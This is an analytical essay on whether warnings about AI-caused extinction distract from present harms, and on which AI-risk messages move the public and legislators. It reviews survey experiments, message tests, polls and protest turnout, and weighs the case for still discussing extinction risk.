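Kayser-Bril notes that none of the executives who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training went on to pause. He also says Elon Musk had used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to derail plans for a high-speed railway in California. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives met and agreed on a strategy, and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked.

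This is evidence about Musk more than about the many scientists with no product to protect who signed similar warnings. A company that sincerely fears extinction may also refuse to pause alone, for the reasons Anthropic gave when it rewrote its safety policy. The motive matters less than it seems, because sincere warnings can distract people too.

Kayser-Bril bases the claim about attention mainly on timing, since politicians took up the idea of extinction only after the warnings of 2023. An American government document from 2016, for instance, discussed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions a similar inference by some critics, who hold that talk of extinction distracted from current harms by increasing hype and investment in AI. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted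 the investment, and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

According to the same analysis, executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could indeed distract from current harms, but recent corporate communications also show strong concern about immediate harms, at least those that affect a company's brand. And the EU's AI Act, Kayser-Bril's main example, ended up with binding duties covering both present and future dangers.

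### What people thought after reading about extinction

Experiments can test the claim about attention, at least for the general public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants recruited in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Everyone came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and nobody took part twice.

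Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows the average rating among people who had read about extinction minus the average in the control group. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if all 69 effects were zero, three or four would be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance, so the p-values in the table are corrected for this.

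| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
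| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly, though only the February increase was statistically significant. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

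The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which is the best evidence for the diversion charge in the three experiments and only just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. It did not recur in June. The unadjusted p-value for the June result was 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.146 and a 95 percent confidence interval of

$$0.11 \pm 1.96 \times 0.146 \approx -0.18\ \text{to}\ +0.40$$

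A fall as large as May's is well outside that range. But June was not an exact repeat, because half the people in May were British and everyone in June was American.

In June, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Kayser-Bril suspects that politicians and journalists found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias, but members of the public evidently worried about present harms without needing a dramatic story.

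The experiments tested the effect of reading five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for three years. Because the control group read nothing, some of the increases may come from reading any bad news about AI. The article's title states flatly that existential risk narratives do not distract, which goes further than this evidence. In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

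### Ministers' time and donors' money

Participants in these experiments could rate every danger highly, because their rating of one didn't limit their ratings of the others. But a minister with an hour for AI, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose among them. Concern about one danger could therefore divert time and money from others, even if it doesn't make voters less worried about them. Journalists could also drop a story about biased software to make room for one about extinction.

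*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on the risks of treating AI as if it were human, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the charge as it applies to individuals, but leaves open whether institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention have been affected. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

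Institutions' actions after the 2023 warnings are mixed evidence on whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from AI's other harms. Three of the four round tables on risk at Bletchley Park dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers had said beforehand that other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. But in August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group had been about $570,000 over five years.

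Neither example shows what the government or the foundation would have done without the warnings. Researchers could get closer to an answer by asking officials and grant-makers to divide a fixed sum among several AI problems after reading different headlines. Participants would have to make trade-offs between the problems, which Hoes and Gilardi's main questions did not require.

### Which messages move people to act

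Campaigners want people to worry about AI, but also to sign petitions, write to politicians and turn up to meetings. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would make 1,063 Americans most likely to do such things. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

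Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and the least compelling. At its simplest, the score for a message in a test of this kind is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most compelling} - \text{times chosen as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

A score of zero means people picked the message as best and worst equally often. This method stops people from calling everything important, which they can do on an ordinary rating scale.

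Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second, and those about existential risk last. All three messages about children did well, making them the most consistent group. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

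The test ranks messages against each other, so a message that comes last may still move people. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt "what's even real anymore" pulled down the whole mental health theme. The test didn't require people to act, and the winning theme, jobs, may be less useful to campaigners than it looks. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

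In a March 2026 trial, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation during the trial.

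The top topic, environmental harm, scored exactly 100, which suggests that the index measures each topic relative to the most effective one. Extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers were willing to act, and an index of this kind does not show how large the effects were. Suppose that zero stood for no effect, and that reading about environmental harm made an extra 10 percent of people willing to act. Reading about extinction would then have made an extra 1.4 percent willing. If the figure for environmental harm were only 2 percent, the scores would be the same, but the difference between the topics would hardly matter to a campaigner.

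Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, a funding proposal from Social Change Lab, warns that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail outside it. It also says that the lab's founder worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion and that the Climate Emergency Fund was among its recent donors. People who know a subject well may write about it more persuasively, though these links are no reason to doubt the random assignment.

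Extinction motivated people least in both tests, but the tests compared it with different themes. The American test had no environmental theme and the British test had none about children, so neither shows which of those two themes motivates people more.

### Why extinction does badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. All three come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly on messages about AI.

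Internet searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out in May 2023 but stayed rare, and the Bletchley Park summit had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered Adam Raine's suicide and the lawsuit against OpenAI. Searches are a rough measure because they jump with the news, and few people who search for a law go on to campaign for one. Still, the coverage of Raine's death and the lawsuit seems to have led more people to look up AI regulation than any warning about risks to humanity did.

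The subject of AI risk may be less of an obstacle than the way people usually present it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was invented and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. Apparently, a danger that has not happened yet can hold people's attention if the story shows it harming a particular person. Trippenbach and colleagues, by contrast, found that a message's theme mattered more than its tactic, so better storytelling might make up for only part of the subject's disadvantage.

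### Stories and facts for state legislators

Politicians decide what goes into a law, and they may respond to different messages from the public. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment on nearly all of them at state level. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed the offices of about 7,300 American state legislators. There were six versions of the email, which combined three kinds of content with two frames:

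- The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or simply some background on the think tank, which served as the control.
- The frame was either economic and geopolitical competition or AI's social and ethical effects.

One story was about growing competition with China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a faulty face recognition match. Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone in the office clicked the links, registered for an AI webinar that December, or attended it.

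According to the abstract of *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, stories increased these responses by 34 percent over the control and expert information increased them by 28 percent. The difference is too small to show that stories work better. Both percentages are relative, so if 5 percent of offices had responded to the control email, a story would have raised that to 6.7 percent.

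The two frames did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party. In Schiff's earlier count of Twitter messages, the public seemed to lead Congress only on AI's economic side. The experiment suggests that a lack of interest in ethics among politicians is probably not the reason. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI responded more, as did offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

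Clicking on a link doesn't commit a legislator to anything, and a staff member may have clicked instead. The experiment also compared the economic vision only with the present-harms critique, so it can't show how legislators would respond to a message about extinction. It took place in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, and legislators might find an email about extinction much less strange now than they would have then.

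### Wide concern, few marchers

Many people say they are worried about extinction from AI, even though messages about it motivate them so little. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published the next month, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. In Britain, *UK Compass*, which surveyed 2,774 adults, reports that the public overwhelmingly favours more active regulation.

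According to polls, millions of people are worried about AI, but few of them join street protests. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and two other groups marched through London to demand a pause in AI development. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a volunteer, called it the biggest protest yet about the use of AI and reported thousands of people, while another account put the number at about 300.

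Part of the explanation is that answering a poll takes almost no effort, and the question itself mentions the danger. When Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. People can be sincerely concerned about human survival when a pollster asks, yet spend most of their time thinking about more immediate problems.

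People may also be concerned about something they consider unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought existential harm less likely than immediate harm but about as serious if it happened. That belief is enough for someone to say they are "somewhat concerned", though perhaps not enough for them to give up free time to act on it.

Fear of extinction is harder to act on than opposition to a data centre. People who oppose a data centre can go to a local planning meeting and may well win, as opponents did in nearly all of November's local ballots. There is no such meeting about extinction, and a few companies in another country may make the decisions that matter. Still, the petition in Social Change Lab's trial suggests that many people will act if somebody asks them and the action is easy.

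The polls also don't show that most Americans hold the existential-risk vision. People who answer "too fast" may be worried about layoffs, children's chatbots or electricity prices, and a poll that combines these worries will find a larger majority than a movement can organise around any one of them. The 64 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that voters would reward members of Congress for supporting the bill to ban superintelligence.

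The public has not embraced the techno-utopian vision either. Only 31 percent of people in the five-country survey were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and men and people with higher incomes were more likely to be optimistic. *UK Compass* quotes a former teacher in Lancashire who said AI was "for those people up there, it's not for us". People who do not expect to share in national growth probably see promises of it in much the same way.

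### The case for still talking about extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risk, but recommend that campaigners begin with jobs and children. Anger about a chatbot's part in a suicide could lead to compulsory testing, outside audits and liability rules, which would also help against more distant dangers. They admit that campaigns could instead produce little more than age limits on chatbots. In 2025, California passed separate laws on companion chatbots and catastrophic risks, and its chatbot rules do nothing to reveal whether a model would deceive its developer.

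The simplest reason to mention extinction is accuracy. A campaigner who fears extinction most but talks only about jobs is hiding the reason for the campaign. Supporters may feel used if they find out, and they may stop campaigning once they have won protection for workers. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess risk in public, objects on related grounds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Whether a danger deserves discussion depends on how likely and severe it is, and a message test measures neither. This argument supports only people who have good evidence that the danger is real.

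Campaigners may also be able to influence policy without mass public support. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how the AI safety movement has mostly played an "inside game", with supporters in AI companies, government and think tanks, and has begun to copy the climate movement's protests only in the past few years. ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, used warnings of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Average scores from a thousand members of the public are a poor guide to what will persuade a legislator who has time to read a long argument and question the experts behind it.

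Mass movements usually begin with a small number of committed people. Trippenbach and colleagues remark that warnings of mortal danger drew many members of the AI safety community to the subject, and suggest that these people are unusual. A message that has no effect on 99 people but persuades one to change careers would come last in a test like theirs, yet a movement could still find its staff that way.

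Trippenbach and colleagues also point out a weakness in the inside game. When the public pays little attention to an issue, insiders and institutions largely decide the outcome, and the technology industry has far more lobbyists than the people who fear extinction. A parliamentarian who signs a statement because of a good briefing may drop the subject after a better briefing from the other side if no voter has ever asked about it.
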